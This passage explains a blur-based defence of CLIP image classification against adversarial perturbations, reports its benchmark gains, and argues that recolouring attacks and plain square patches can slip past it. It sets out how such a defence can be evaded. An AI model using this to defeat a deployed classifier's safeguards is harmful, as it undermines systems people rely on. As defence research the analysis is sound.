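2. Run CLIP's image encoder on both versions and measure the cosine similarity between the two representations.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, classify the original image as usual.
4. Otherwise, use gradients to make small changes to the image that move its representation towards that of the blurred version and away from that of the original. Classify the best result.

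Blurring also removes details that CLIP needs to tell similar classes apart, so the defence doesn't simply classify the blurred version. Across 16 image datasets, Nie and colleagues report that the defence beat the best earlier one by an average of 6.9% under PGD and 18.1% under a stronger gradient-based attack.

Fine detail is efficient for an attacker who must keep each change small. When Nie and colleagues restricted an attack to broad, smooth patterns, it needed a limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns did at 2/255. An attacker who can recolour the whole photograph has no such limit.

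Blurring can't undo a recolouring. A blur averages neighbouring pixels within each channel, while channel mixing takes a weighted sum of the channels at each pixel, so blurring a recoloured image gives the same result as recolouring a blurred one. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have red values of 0.2 and 0.6 and green values of 0.4 and 0.8. Averaging the pixels first gives 0.4 for red and 0.6 for green, which mix equally to 0.5. Mixing the channels first gives 0.3 and 0.7, which also average to 0.5.

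Except where values clip, blurring a recoloured photograph gives the same result as recolouring the blurred photograph. The two versions that the defence compares have the same wrong colours, so their representations may well be similar enough for the image to pass as unaltered. If it doesn't pass, the defence's fourth step moves it towards a target that still has the wrong colours.

This kind of defence is better suited to textured patches, because much of their effect can lie in fine detail, as Shao's blurring test showed. A plain square has fine detail only at its border. Blurring softens the edges, which may help if the network was responding to them, but the middle of the square stays the same colour and the square still hides part of the object. A defence that works against textured patches may therefore fail against plain squares and needs a separate test on them.
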